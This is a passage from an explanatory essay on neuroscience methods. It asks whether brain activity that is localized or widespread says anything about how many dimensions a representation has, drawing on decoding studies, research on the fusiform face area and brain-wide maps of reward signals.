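Voxel-by-voxel tests detected the first kind of unit but missed the second. Searchlights detected the second kind only if the units were packed together. Whole-brain classifiers can combine signals from anywhere, but when there are far more voxels than images, they need a penalty to stop them from fitting noise. A ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, gave every unit some weight, so the result did not show which ones mattered. A LASSO penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero, consistently selected only three units.

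Cox and Rogers then tried the sparse-overlapping-sets (SOS) LASSO. It also favours a small number of voxels, but it prefers those voxels to lie in the same neighbourhoods, both within a brain and across people. For voxel weights $w_i$ and neighbourhoods $G$, the penalty is

$$h=\sum_G\left[(1-\gamma)\sum_{i\in G}|w_i|+\gamma\sqrt{\sum_{i\in G}w_i^2}\right]$$

The second term produces the grouping. If we ignore the overlap between neighbourhoods, two weights of 1 add a penalty of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, when they are in the same neighbourhood, but 2 when they are in different ones. The data determine $\gamma$, the importance of grouping, so neighbourhoods can have little effect if they do not help prediction. In the simulations, SOS LASSO classified new items with 68% accuracy, compared with 57% for LASSO and 59% for ridge. It also found nearly all of the second kind of unit in both layouts.

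The brain data came from ten people who had looked at 30 celebrities, 30 famous places and 30 objects. Each method was used to find activity that distinguished the celebrities' faces from the places and objects.

| Method | Signals it is suited to finding | Result for faces |
|---|---|---|
| Voxel-by-voxel test | Single voxels that respond in the same direction at the same place in most people | Less activity near a region that responds to scenes |
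| Searchlight | Patterns within a small sphere, at a similar place in most people | Areas towards the back and underside of the brain |
| LASSO | Patterns over a few voxels anywhere | Areas similar to those from the searchlight |
| SOS LASSO | Patterns over a few voxels anywhere, preferably in similar neighbourhoods across people | A network in all four lobes |

LASSO and SOS LASSO were about equally accurate, at 89% and 87%, so accuracy could not show which map was right. Cox and Rogers therefore removed the regions that neuroscientists usually associate with faces and places. SOS LASSO still reached 87% with the remaining voxels, and 86% with only the frontal and parietal lobes. Ordinary LASSO reached 82% in those two lobes, although it had not selected them when given the whole brain. It seems to have left them out because voxels elsewhere were already enough for accurate predictions.

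Cox and Rogers found a localized signal in the usual areas when they used SOS LASSO to separate places from other images. This is good evidence that the wide map for faces is not simply a by-product of the method.

Researchers who study face areas disagree about whether all four lobes take part in perceiving faces, and the wide map does not show that they do. The faces belonged to celebrities, and people had to rate how much they liked them, so some of the activity may reflect recognizing a person or thinking about them. Cox and Rogers link several of the regions to social cognition. The map is widespread in that it spans four lobes, but the best models selected only about 300 voxels per person.

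We can infer even less from the map about how many dimensions the concept has. Each person's classifier uses voxels from four lobes but, like a probe, reads their activity along one direction in activation space. Separate parts of the brain can each support the same distinction, which we would also expect if one quantity were represented in many places, but this doesn't rule out further dimensions.

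### Decodable is not the same as used

Like the probes that succeed at nearly every layer of a language model, these classifiers may rely on information that the system itself does not use. Hebart and Baker (2017) trace some of the confusion about decoding to its mixed origins. Engineers use decoding to make predictions and welcome any information that improves them, whereas neuroscientists want to know how the brain works, so they care where the information comes from.

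In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) examine what they call the decoder's dictum, the assumption that if an analyst can decode information from a pattern of activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. In their sense, a pattern represents information only if it correlates with the information and also plays a role in the system because of the information it carries.

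The argument for the dictum is that linear classifiers are simple. A linear classifier only adds up weighted inputs, which a single neuron could plausibly do. According to the argument, the next stage of the brain can therefore extract any information that a linear classifier can. A sufficiently powerful nonlinear classifier might extract almost anything, including information that no part of the brain could.

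Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" because they use any difference between conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. Their main example is the primary visual cortex (V1), the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. Neurons there respond to the orientation of edges, and classifiers can decode orientation from fMRI scans of the area. But the neurons are arranged in columns too fine for ordinary voxels to resolve, and researchers disagree about whether the classifiers detect slight imbalances in how voxels sample the columns, large-scale biases in the brain's map of the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the images. So even where we know that the brain represents orientation, we cannot assume that the classifier uses the same signal as the brain.

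Higher decoding accuracy in a brain area doesn't necessarily mean that the area uses the information more. In one study that Ritchie and colleagues cite, classifiers decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1, but only 65% from V5/MT+, an area specialized for motion. Decoding can also miss information that is present. In macaques, researchers could not decode face identity from fMRI scans of certain areas, although single-neuron recordings showed that those areas carried it strongly. A map of decoding accuracy may therefore include areas that do not use the information and leave out areas that do.

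Researchers can also mislabel the information they decode. In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, Gessell, Geib and De Brigard imagine a neuroscientist who trains a classifier to separate living from non-living things. A second neuroscientist finds the images and brain scans without their labels and notices that all the living things are small and all the non-living things are large. The same patterns can therefore be used equally well to decode size. A new experiment with large animals and small tools could separate the two properties, but another property might still coincide with the categories.

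Difficulty is one such property. Discover Magazine gives the example of people imagining apples or bananas, who may find it easier to imagine whichever one they had for breakfast. A region that responds to effort would then distinguish the two fruits within each person, even though it carries no information about fruit. Since many regions respond to effort, a map of where "fruit" can be decoded could cover much of the brain and still reflect one quantity, how hard people are trying.

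Locating the decoded information is also difficult. *A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis* argues that a classifier's weights do not reliably show which regions matter, partly because they vary from run to run. According to Gessell and colleagues, simulations in that study showed that almost any voxel could rank among the "most informative". Cox and Rogers guarded against this by repeating their analysis 1,000 times with shuffled labels and keeping only places selected in at least eight of the ten people, which never happened with the shuffled labels. That check can show that a selection is consistent, but not that the brain uses the selected signal.

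The main reply to this critique is that researchers can link decoding to behaviour. Williams and colleagues asked people to tell shapes apart and found that a classifier could decode a shape's category from two parts of the visual cortex. In the lateral occipital complex, an area involved in recognizing objects, it could do so only when people answered correctly. In the early visual areas, the classifier's accuracy did not depend on whether people were right. This suggests that only the information in the lateral occipital complex guided their answers. Comparing correct and incorrect answers in this way could narrow a map of all decodable information to the places most likely to matter for the task.

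Ritchie and colleagues agree that this strengthens the case but do not think it is enough. Activity in V1 can predict whether a person sees an illusion, yet V1 may only influence later areas that represent what the person sees. A region can also hold information that varies closely with behaviour, but in a form that other regions must transform before they can use it. In both cases, decoding would predict behaviour without showing that the region represents the decoded information.

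Ritchie and colleagues propose a more demanding test, in which a psychological model predicts behaviour from the arrangement of the activity patterns. For example, if a classifier draws a boundary between animals and objects, those whose patterns lie far from the boundary should be easy cases, which people classify faster. Two studies found this relationship. Another approach compares how similar the activity patterns are with how similar people judge the things themselves to be. Sha and colleagues did this for many animals and objects, using patterns from throughout the brain. A single dimension, from less to more animate, best accounted for the patterns that matched people's judgements. Ritchie and colleagues do not think such results are enough to establish what the brain represents, but they consider them better evidence than decoding alone.

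## Face-selective cortex, a localized response with many dimensions inside it

Nearly everyone has a patch of cortex on the underside of the temporal lobe that responds more strongly to faces than to other things. Neuroscientists call it the fusiform face area (FFA) because it lies on a ridge called the fusiform gyrus. It is the best-known category-selective region (one that responds more to one category than to others), which makes it a good test of whether a localized correlate implies a simple construct.

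Even the response to faces is localized only to a degree. Blauch, Plaut and colleagues (2025), in *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex*, describe a general consensus that there are two face-selective areas on the fusiform gyrus and another further back, in the occipital lobe. The number and size of these areas vary from person to person. *Concurrent category-selective neural activity across the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* reports recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 140 people with epilepsy. Face-selective activity appeared all along the underside of the occipital and temporal lobes, and became more selective towards the front. The fusiform face area (FFA) is therefore part of a larger face-selective region, which is still a small part of the brain.

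### How selective is the face area?

Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) gave the FFA its name. They scanned 15 people while they looked at faces and common objects. In 12 of them, an area of the fusiform gyrus was significantly more active for faces than for objects. Because its position varied, they marked the area separately in each person. They then ran new comparisons inside it, each with five people.

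The area responded more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, and more to faces than to houses. It also responded more to faces with the hair hidden than to hands, even when people had to attend to both faces and hands because they were comparing each picture with the one before. These results count against the idea that the area responds to any human body part, or to whatever people attend to most.

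Each comparison used the average response of the whole area. Like a single voxel's reading, this average can show a preference but not how many dimensions the neurons' responses have.

Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001) kept the voxels separate. Six people looked at pictures of faces, cats, houses, chairs, bottles, scissors and shoes, and at scrambled pictures. The researchers split each person's data in half and subtracted each voxel's average over all eight categories. They checked whether, for example, the pattern for shoes in one half correlated better with the pattern for shoes in the other half than with the pattern for bottles. This identified the right category in 96% of comparisons. When they removed the voxels that responded most to either of the two categories, accuracy fell only to 94%. They concluded that the representations of faces and objects are widely distributed and overlap.

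The 96% accuracy also requires more than one linear dimension, at least in the ventral temporal cortex as a whole. If all eight patterns lay on one line in activation space, each category would be on one side of the average or the other after the subtraction. Patterns on the same side would be scaled copies of each other, and because correlation ignores scale, the method would do no better than chance at telling them apart. Accuracy would be highest with four categories on each side. The method would then get 16 of the 28 pairs right, plus half of the other 12, for an accuracy of 79%.

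Spiridon and Kanwisher (2002) extended Haxby's method to the FFA and to the parahippocampal place area (PPA), which prefers scenes and buildings. Using responses from the whole visual pathway, they could distinguish categories even when the pictures in a category differed in viewpoint or showed different examples. Using the FFA alone, they could distinguish faces from bottles very well, but could not accurately distinguish bottles from shoes. The same was true of the PPA for pairs that did not include its preferred category. They concluded that each region is mainly involved in analysing one class of stimulus.

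This is also what we would expect if the FFA's responses lay on a single line, with faces at one end and everything else close together at the other. Of the early experiments, this one comes closest to supporting the view that the region has one dimension. But the region is small and was scanned coarsely, so noise could have hidden weak differences between bottles and shoes. The experiment also compared only categories, so it did not test how the response varies from one face to another. A region could represent twenty independent properties of every face even if it could not distinguish bottles from shoes.

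### Faces or expertise?

Isabel Gauthier and her colleagues proposed that the FFA supports expertise in telling apart things that have the same parts in the same arrangement. People develop this expertise with faces, but the FFA would also support it for any other category in which a person had acquired it.

To test this, Gauthier, Tarr and colleagues (1999) used "greebles", computer-generated figures that share a body plan and differ in the shape of their small protruding parts. People practised until they could identify individual greebles quickly, and their FFA's response to greebles increased as they became experts. In 2000, Gauthier's team reported that the area also responded more to cars in car experts and to birds in bird experts. Other researchers have since found similar effects for chess positions and X-rays.

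Defenders of a face-specific area reply that greebles look a little like faces, and that experts may simply pay more attention to the things they know about. They also suggest that coarse voxels might have mixed face-selective neurons with neighbouring neurons that respond to objects. McGugin, Gatenby and colleagues (2012) addressed this last objection with high-resolution scans and found that the response to cars rose with car expertise even in highly face-selective parts of the FFA.

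Evidence from brain damage favours the defenders. Rezlescu, Barton and colleagues (2014) trained two people who had lost the ability to recognize faces, and both learned to recognize greebles normally. If recognizing faces and recognizing greebles depended on the same tissue, the damage should have impaired both.

Experience can produce a category-selective region. Blauch and colleagues note that virtually all readers have an area that responds preferentially to written words, while people who cannot read lack it. Reading is too recent for a dedicated region to have evolved. A localized response therefore need not reflect an innate module, although the FFA might still be one.

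Neither account suggests that the FFA's code has only one dimension. They disagree about which things the region distinguishes, but both hold that it tells apart many similar individuals. A single linear quantity could only rank faces along a scale, so it could not distinguish two faces with the same rank.

### Damage and electrical stimulation

People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, have great difficulty recognizing faces, sometimes even those of their own family. After a car accident, a patient known as C.K. struggled to recognize everyday objects but was very good at recognizing faces if they were upright and undistorted. These cases suggest that recognizing faces and recognizing objects depend on partly different brain tissue.

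Most people with face blindness have difficulties that are not limited to faces, as Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues point out in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex* (2024). An intact FFA also does not guarantee normal face recognition. Rossion and colleagues (2003) studied a woman with face blindness whose right FFA still responded more to faces than to objects. Her injury had damaged the face-selective area further back in the right occipital lobe, which suggests that normal face recognition needs several areas working together.

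Electrical stimulation gives more precise evidence. Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues (2012) studied a patient who had electrodes on the surface of his brain for epilepsy treatment. Two of them, 1 cm apart, lay over face-selective parts of the fusiform gyrus. When the researchers passed a current between these two electrodes, the patient saw the faces of people in the room change shape. This is strong evidence that activity in the area affects how faces look, rather than merely accompanying the perception of them.

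In monkeys, Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017) stimulated face patches, small areas that resemble the face-selective regions in humans. This strongly distorted the monkeys' perception of faces and had no effect on their perception of many other objects. But it did affect how they perceived some objects with a roughly face-like shape, such as apples, and even a few that had not activated the patch. A region can therefore influence the perception of objects other than those it responds to most strongly.

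These experiments show that face-selective tissue matters for seeing faces, but they don't reveal its internal structure. An injury or a current affects many thousands of neurons at once, so it could disrupt face perception whether the tissue represents faces along a few dimensions or many. To learn about dimensions from stimulation, researchers would have to change one property of a perceived face, such as its width, without changing others, and then count how many properties they could change independently.

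### From similarity judgements to cortex

Researchers can also look for dimensions in behaviour. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* (Contier, Baker and Hebart, 2024) used 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people. For each judgement, a person saw pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out. Choosing the hammer from a dog, a cat and a hammer suggests that being an animal matters to how people see objects. Earlier work had derived 66 dimensions from such choices, with labels such as "animal-related", "head-related" and "repetitive/spiky". Together, these dimensions predict the choices nearly as well as the noise in the data allows.

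Contier and colleagues wanted to know where the brain's responses follow these dimensions. Three people had looked at 8,740 pictures of 720 kinds of object in a scanner. The researchers adapted CLIP, an artificial network trained on images and text, to estimate each picture's position on all 66 dimensions. For every voxel $v$, they then found the weights that best predicted its response to a picture:

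$$y_v=\beta_{1v}x_1+\beta_{2v}x_2+\dots+\beta_{66v}x_{66}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_{66}$ are the picture's values on the dimensions, and the weights show how strongly the voxel responds to each one. The researchers tested the predictions on scanning sessions they had not used to find the weights.

The dimensions predicted activity across much of the visual cortex and in some frontal regions. Contier and colleagues call these responses "distributed", meaning only that they are not locally confined, without claiming a distributed coding scheme. Each dimension is defined as a single number for each picture, yet individual dimensions correlated with activity across large areas.

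The FFA responded mainly to a handful of dimensions, including those related to heads, body parts, people and animals. The extrastriate body area (EBA), which responds most strongly to bodies, had a very similar profile. The two regions differed mainly in how strongly they responded to the head-related dimension. Face- and body-selective regions responded to fewer dimensions than other parts of the visual cortex, and the early visual areas responded to many. Contier and colleagues therefore treat category selectivity as a special case in which a region responds to only a few of the dimensions represented more widely.

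They also compared the dimensions with ordinary category labels. In higher-level visual areas, a model with 30 of the dimensions and a model with 52 categories both explained the same 19% of the explainable variance (the median across voxels). The dimensions explained another 10% that the categories did not, while the categories added only 2%. This favours the dimensional model, though some of its advantage may come from its finer scale. A category label is either yes or no, whereas a dimension can take many values and differ between two pictures of the same kind of object.

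Even if each voxel in a region responds to several dimensions, the region's activity may vary along only one. Suppose every voxel had a weight of 2 for "head-related" and 1 for "animal-related". All the voxels would rise and fall together, and the region's activity would lie on one line. If half of them had the weights reversed, the activity would spread over a plane. The activity has more than one dimension only if the relative weights differ between voxels, not just their overall strength.

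### Several dimensions in the most selective voxels

Van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs (2026), in *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, first posted in 2025, provide evidence on this point. They began with brain activity instead of judgements. Four people had each looked at 10,000 photographs of natural scenes, three times each, in a powerful scanner with voxels 1.8 mm wide. The researchers put the responses of each person's FFA in a table $X$, with a row for each picture and a column for each voxel. They then looked for two smaller tables whose product comes close to $X$:

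$$X_{iv}\approx\sum_{d=1}^{k}W_{id}H_{dv}$$

$W_{id}$ is how strongly picture $i$ engages dimension $d$, and $H_{dv}$ is how much that dimension contributes to voxel $v$. The method is called non-negative matrix factorization because none of the entries can be negative. Dimensions therefore cannot cancel each other out, which tends to make each one easier to interpret.

The method requires a value for $k$, the number of dimensions. Van Dyck and colleagues tried values up to 100 and chose the one that best predicted held-out parts of the table. Because different runs can produce different answers, they repeated the factorization 100 times and kept what recurred. They then matched the dimensions across the four people, using pictures that everyone had seen.

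Eight dimensions in the FFA, 20 in the EBA and 10 in the PPA were consistent across people. To label each dimension, 38 other people described what its highest-scoring pictures had in common. The FFA had dimensions for faces, bodies, groups of people and sports, but also for animals, food and text. Its eight dimensions accounted for about a third of the variance in the voxels' responses. Eight is not a complete count, because the FFA also had dimensions that were less consistent from person to person.

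To test whether the eight dimensions were all versions of one "faceness" scale, which ranks faces first, then bodies, then text, Van Dyck and colleagues measured the similarity of the dimensions' response profiles (their scores across pictures). All the profiles were alike at first, with similarities above 0.64. After the researchers subtracted the mean profile, the average similarities in the FFA fell to between −0.13 and −0.14, which they took as evidence against a single scale.

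The low average is weaker evidence than it seems, because subtracting the mean of the eight profiles from each one forces the remainders to add up to zero. If the remainders have equal length, their average similarity must then be exactly −1/7, or about −0.14, whatever the profiles were. Eight copies of one profile, each with unrelated noise added, would give the same result.

Other parts of the study are more persuasive. It found matching dimensions in four different brains, which noise would not produce. Under a simple faceness scale, the face-related profiles should have been similar to each other and opposite to the food and text profiles, but the similarities were about equally low within and between these groups. Most of the dimensions also formed separate clusters within each region. The weights therefore differ from voxel to voxel, as they must for the region's activity to have several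 linear dimensions.

The face area might still contain a core of purely face-selective voxels surrounded by less selective ones. To check, van Dyck and colleagues gave each voxel a sparseness score, calculated from its weights $x_1,\dots,x_n$ on the $n$ dimensions:

$$s=\frac{\sqrt{n}-\sum_i|x_i|\Big/\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

The score is 1 if the voxel responds to a single dimension and 0 if it responds equally to all of them. The fraction in the numerator is the square root of the participation ratio of the weights' absolute values, so the score can be converted into an effective number of dimensions. With eight dimensions, a score of 0.5 corresponds to about 3.7 effective dimensions.

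Van Dyck and colleagues found that highly face-selective voxels also responded to the dimensions for bodies and animals. If the most face-selective voxels responded only to faces, sparseness would rise with selectivity. The correlation between the two was close to zero in the EBA and PPA, and 0.23 in the FFA, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). With four participants, this does not rule out some narrowing of responses in the most selective voxels.

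Many dimensions also appeared well beyond the region where the researchers found them. Dimensions from the FFA helped predict activity in body-selective areas. A face dimension from the EBA appeared in the FFA, several other face-selective areas and part of the prefrontal cortex. A text dimension from the FFA extended into the area selective for written words. A map of any one of these dimensions would therefore look widespread, even though a map of selectivity for faces in the same brains would look localized.

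This method is biased towards sparse solutions because it requires non-negative entries, and a different set of pictures could produce different dimensions. The method mostly found differences between faces and other things. None of the FFA's eight dimensions separated one part of the face from another, perhaps because faces in natural photographs are often small. The study shows that a face-selective region has several dimensions, but not how many dimensions distinguish one face from another.

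### How many axes describe a face?

The best evidence for many dimensions within face-selective cortex comes from single neurons in monkeys. Chang and Tsao (2017) generated 2,000 faces on a computer, each defined by 50 numbers. Half the numbers described shape, such as the outline of the face and the positions of its features. The other half described appearance, such as shading and skin tone, after adjusting for shape. Chang and Tsao then recorded from 205 neurons in the face patches of macaques.

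A simple formula captured much of how a neuron responded. If $f$ is the list of 50 numbers for a face, the firing rate of neuron $j$ was roughly

$$r_j=a_j\cdot f+b_j$$

where $a_j$ is a direction in the space of faces and $b_j$ is a constant. The neuron fires more as the face moves along its preferred direction, and hardly changes when the face moves at right angles to it. Two faces can therefore look very different and still produce the same response in that neuron, if they are equally far along its preferred direction.

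Each neuron's response gives only one number, but different neurons had different preferred directions. By combining the responses of about 200 neurons, Chang and Tsao could estimate the 50 numbers for a face and reconstruct a picture that closely resembled the one the monkey had seen. If all the neurons had shared a direction, the reconstructions would have varied along a single scale, such as from narrow faces to wide ones. The neurons came from small patches of cortex defined by their strong preference for faces, so the preference was localized even though the code had many dimensions.

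The number 50 reflects how Chang and Tsao built their faces. They could not have found more than 50 linear dimensions with faces that varied in only 50 ways, and a more detailed set might have revealed others. The other dimension counts for faces and objects also depend on how researchers obtained them:

| Study | What the dimensions describe | Number | What the number depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
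| Contier and colleagues | Differences between objects that affect people's judgements | 66 | The objects and the odd-one-out task |
| Van Dyck and colleagues | Differences between pictures that affect the human FFA | 8 | The pictures and the requirement that dimensions match across four people |
| Chang and Tsao | Differences between computer-generated faces | 50 | The number of ways in which the researchers let faces vary |

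The monkey recordings don't settle whether the code is specific to faces. Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) recorded responses to hundreds of objects in and around macaque face patches. A neuron's responses to non-face objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces. They argued that these neurons are best understood by their directions in a general object space, where faces lie far out along some directions.

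Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that both descriptions can be true of the same neurons at different moments. When a face appears, neurons in the face patches first use a general code suited to detecting faces. In under 20 milliseconds, the whole population then switches to a face-specific code and begins to respond to additional dimensions that help tell faces apart. This switch did not happen for other objects. fMRI is too slow to separate the two codes.

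### What the two sides disagree about

Experts agree that category-selective areas respond selectively, but they disagree about what the areas do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Visual Cognitive Neuroscience* describes the areas' responses as reliable and selective, and says researchers still debate whether their functions are specific to a category. *Rethinking category-selectivity* also accepts that some areas have a robust preference for faces, but disputes what those areas are for.

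In *The fusiform face area*, Kanwisher and Yovel (2006) argue that this region (the FFA) is specialized for faces. They acknowledge the popular view that complex mental functions depend on "distributed and overlapping neural networks", but see face perception as an exception. Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) later tested the FFA's preference for faces much more stringently than a comparison with houses and hands could. They built artificial networks that predict the FFA's response to new images, then used them to find or generate images with the highest predicted responses. All of the resulting images were clearly faces.

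Studies that do not start from a list of categories also find selectivity for faces. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) reports a factorization of brain responses to 1,000 images. One component in the ventral visual pathway, which includes the FFA, correlated at 0.80 with people's ratings of how prominent faces were in the images. Other components correlated less strongly with bodies, scenes, food and text. In *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex*, Van Dyck and Dobs (2026) used images from hundreds of object categories to confirm the selectivity for faces, bodies and scenes, and found previously unreported selectivities. These results make it hard to argue that the preference for faces is just a product of the few categories early researchers chose.

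Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2025), in the published version of *Rethinking category-selectivity*, argue that these results still don't reveal what the regions do. (Ritchie also co-wrote the 2017 critique of decoding.) They note that the FFA's responses to 720 object concepts are graded, with no clean break between faces and everything else. In their view, the visual cortex represents the properties that people need for natural behaviour. A face matters because someone may want to recognize a person, read an expression or follow a gaze, and the label "face" doesn't distinguish between these uses.

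In the commentary *Visual cortex through the lens of language*, Wen and Bi (2025) agree that researchers should look beyond categories, but ask which behaviours matter most. People do many things with what they see, so "behaviourally relevant" explains little unless researchers specify which behaviours shape the cortex. Wen and Bi's main candidate is language. They cite experiments in which nine-month-old babies saw several animals and then a new animal beside something else, such as a fruit. The babies formed the category only if they had heard a new word, rather than a tone, with each animal.

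It is unclear whether the behavioural account competes with category selectivity. In their reply to the commentaries, Ritchie and colleagues acknowledged that some had raised important issues about how far their framework contrasts with it. Van Dyck and colleagues see the category-based and dimensional accounts as complementary descriptions of the same organization. A stronger test would change people's task but keep the pictures the same. If the FFA represents whatever the current behaviour requires, the dimensions of its activity should change with the task, and some of them should predict how well people perform it.

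A localized preference for faces doesn't imply a one-dimensional code, whether the region is specialized for faces or serves several behaviours. If Kanwisher and Yovel are right that it is specialized, it still has to distinguish a great many faces, and Chang and Tsao's recordings show how a small patch of face-selective cortex could do so. If it serves several behaviours, its activity will probably need dimensions for those as well. A preference only means that the average response is higher for faces than for other things. It doesn't describe how activity varies from face to face, or how the neurons' responses are correlated.

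The upper limit that spread places on dimensionality doesn't help either, because even a small region contains many units. A cubic centimetre of cortex holds about 170 voxels of the size van Dyck and colleagues used, and millions of neurons. Localization would force the code to be simple at any one moment only if it were far more extreme, with one neuron carrying everything the brain represented about faces.

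## Reward, a simple quantity with correlates across the brain

Face-selective cortex shows that a localized response does not imply a simple code. Reward experiments can test the opposite inference, that a widespread response implies many dimensions. Nobody knows in advance how many dimensions morality has, but in many reward experiments the researchers define the reward and each trial has only two possible outcomes. One number can therefore describe the outcome, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If even this variable has correlates nearly everywhere in the brain, widespread correlates alone are not a sign of many dimensions.

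### Wins and losses in the human brain

Neuroscientists have traditionally associated reward with the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain. Vickery, Chun and Lee (2011) looked for signs of it in the rest of the brain. They scanned people playing rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies for money, and trained classifiers to tell wins from losses. According to the Yale Daily News, there were 24 players, and the classifiers succeeded in 37 of 43 brain regions for matching pennies, while the usual comparison of activity levels found only about eight. When Vickery divided the brain into more than 270,000 small areas, over 30% distinguished wins from losses, compared with 8% by the usual method.

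In the same brains, the figure was 86% for large regions and about 30% for small areas. Part of the gap is probably due to region size. The signals were also weak. Michael Anderson, a cognitive scientist who commented on the study, pointed out that the classifiers did only slightly better than chance in individual regions.

In the Kavli Foundation's *In The Brain, Winning Is Everywhere* (2011), Vickery reasoned that the brain works to maximize survival and reproduction, so reward should matter to all cognitive functions and therefore to most regions. He did not take this to mean that reward is many things. Young and Dungan drew nearly the opposite conclusion about morality from a similarly wide map.

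Electrodes inside the brain measure neural activity more directly than blood oxygen does. *Expectation modulates neural representations of valence throughout the human brain* reports recordings from 4,306 electrodes in 39 neurosurgical patients, who were learning which of two options was more likely to bring a reward. The researchers used fast electrical activity (70 to 200 cycles per second) as an indicator of how much nearby neurons were firing. In widespread regions, the response to reward depended on what the patient had expected. Some of these regions receive few connections from the midbrain's dopamine neurons, the best-known source of reward signals. Stronger responses to unexpected gains were associated with better learning, although this doesn't show that every responding region contributed to it.

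Because expectation matters, a two-valued outcome can produce more than one quantity in the brain. *Asymmetric coding of reward prediction errors in human insula and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex* describes a timing task designed to separate two of them. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that ten patients succeeded about 74% of the time in easy blocks and 20% of the time in hard ones. Suppose a patient counts a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and expects to win at those rates. The prediction error, which is the outcome minus the expectation, is then:

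| | Win | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Easy block | +0.26 | −0.74 |
| Hard block | +0.80 | −0.20 |

A region that tracks the signed error responds more to every win than to any loss, while a region that tracks only the size of the error, or surprise, responds most to wins in hard blocks and losses in easy ones. In an experiment with only easy blocks, the surprise region would still respond differently to wins and losses, so a map would show it as a correlate of reward. Vickery's games largely avoid this problem because players were as likely to win as to lose, so neither outcome should have been more surprising on average.

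### Three two-valued variables in the mouse brain

The most complete map of this kind comes from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration in which 12 laboratories ran the same experiment on mice. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Angelaki, Benson and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings of 621,733 units from 139 mice, covering 279 brain areas. Some units were single neurons, and others were groups of neurons whose signals the electrodes could not separate. The main analysis used 62,857 well-isolated neurons in the 201 regions with enough data.

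On each trial, a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring the patch to the centre. A correct turn earned a drop of water, and an error brought half a second of white noise and a short wait. Angelaki and colleagues looked for correlates of three variables, each with two values: the side of the stimulus, the direction of the turn (the mouse's choice) and the feedback.

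They tested for significant correlates in three ways. First, they used classifiers to try to predict the variable from the activity of a region's neurons. Second, they compared each neuron's activity between trials that differed in one variable while others were held constant. Third, they pooled a region's neurons from all the mice and measured how far apart the neurons' average activity was under the two conditions.

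| Variable | Regions found by classifiers | Regions found by single-neuron tests | Regions found by pooled analysis | Share of neurons that responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus side | 40 (20%) | 19 (9%) | 104 (52%) | 0.5% |
| Choice | 172 (86%) | 120 (60%) | 115 (57%) | 4% |
| Feedback | 198 (99%) | 193 (96%) | 200 (over 99%) | About half in the most responsive regions |

Classifiers detected feedback in five times as many regions as the stimulus, and single-neuron tests detected it in ten times as many. The number of values cannot explain this difference, because feedback and the stimulus each have two. How widespread an effect appears also depends on whether one counts neurons or regions. In the row for choice, only 4% of neurons responded, but they were scattered widely enough to make 60% of regions significant.

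The researchers found responses to the stimulus in fewer parts of the brain partly because of where they placed their probes. Many visual neurons respond only to one part of the visual field, and the researchers inserted the probes on a regular grid, so they often recorded neurons that don't respond to the patch's position. Even in the visual cortex, no more than about 10% of neurons responded to which side the stimulus was on.

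Timing also mattered, because the classifiers and single-neuron tests used only the first 100 milliseconds after the patch appeared. The signal reached the primary visual cortex after about 42 milliseconds but took 100 to 120 milliseconds to reach several areas of the midbrain and hindbrain. The pooled analysis followed activity for 150 milliseconds and had less noise, which may be why it detected the stimulus in 104 regions. The 100-millisecond window also ended before the mouse had done much in response to the patch, whereas a mouse that has just received water is already licking.

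### Licking, noise and arousal

That difference suggests an objection to using reward as a test. The variable has two values, but the event is more complicated. A drop of water comes with the click of a valve, a taste and a bout of licking, and an error comes with a loud noise. Each of these could activate its own set of brain regions. The activity might then vary in many independent ways, even though the researchers label every trial "correct" or "incorrect". In that case, the effect's wide spread across the brain would be a sign of many dimensions after all.

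For the mice, much of this objection is right. During reward delivery, activity in several regions rose and fell together about ten times a second, closely following the animals' licking. This rhythm was absent after errors. Angelaki and colleagues take it as a sign that movement influenced the activity more than the reward's abstract value did. Activity in the inferior colliculus, which relays sound, peaked at the start and end of the noise burst. In most regions, the activity of more than half of the neurons also correlated with movements of the nose, paws or tongue, or with pupil size.

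The study's controls deal mainly with the task, not with the mouse's reactions to the outcome. The single-neuron tests held other task variables constant, but this is only partly possible for feedback, because the side of the stimulus and the direction of the turn together determine whether the mouse is right. Slow drifts in the recordings can create false correlations, so the researchers compared their classifiers' results with those from simulated behaviour.

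They also built a model that predicted each neuron's firing from the stimulus, the movement and speed of the wheel, the feedback, and which side was currently more likely. Reward explained more of the firing than anything else in this model, though on average it accounted for less than 1% of the variance. The model did not include licking or pupil size, so any firing that licking caused would count as a response to reward. Surprise may also have influenced the firing, because the mice were right on 81% of trials and so probably found errors more surprising than rewards. Angelaki and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the more abstract response to reward from the response to licking.

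Other experiments have separated them in single regions. Ottenheimer and colleagues gave five rats sucrose or maltodextrin, two sweet rewards with equal calories. The rats preferred sucrose when free to choose, but licked similarly for both during the task. The 436 neurons recorded in the ventral pallidum, part of the basal ganglia, still fired more on average for sucrose. Licking cannot easily explain that difference, although taste might.

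People who play for money do not lick or taste anything, but winning still has side effects. The psychologist Kent Berridge suggested to the Yale Daily News that some of Vickery's signals might come from thinking about or remembering the emotions of winning or losing. *Outcome contingency selectively affects the neural coding of outcomes but not of tasks* raises a similar concern about decoding high and low rewards from the striatum and large parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex, because a larger reward may change how closely people pay attention or how they prepare to move. Removing the effect of reaction times made little difference to the results, but reaction time is only a rough guide to attention.

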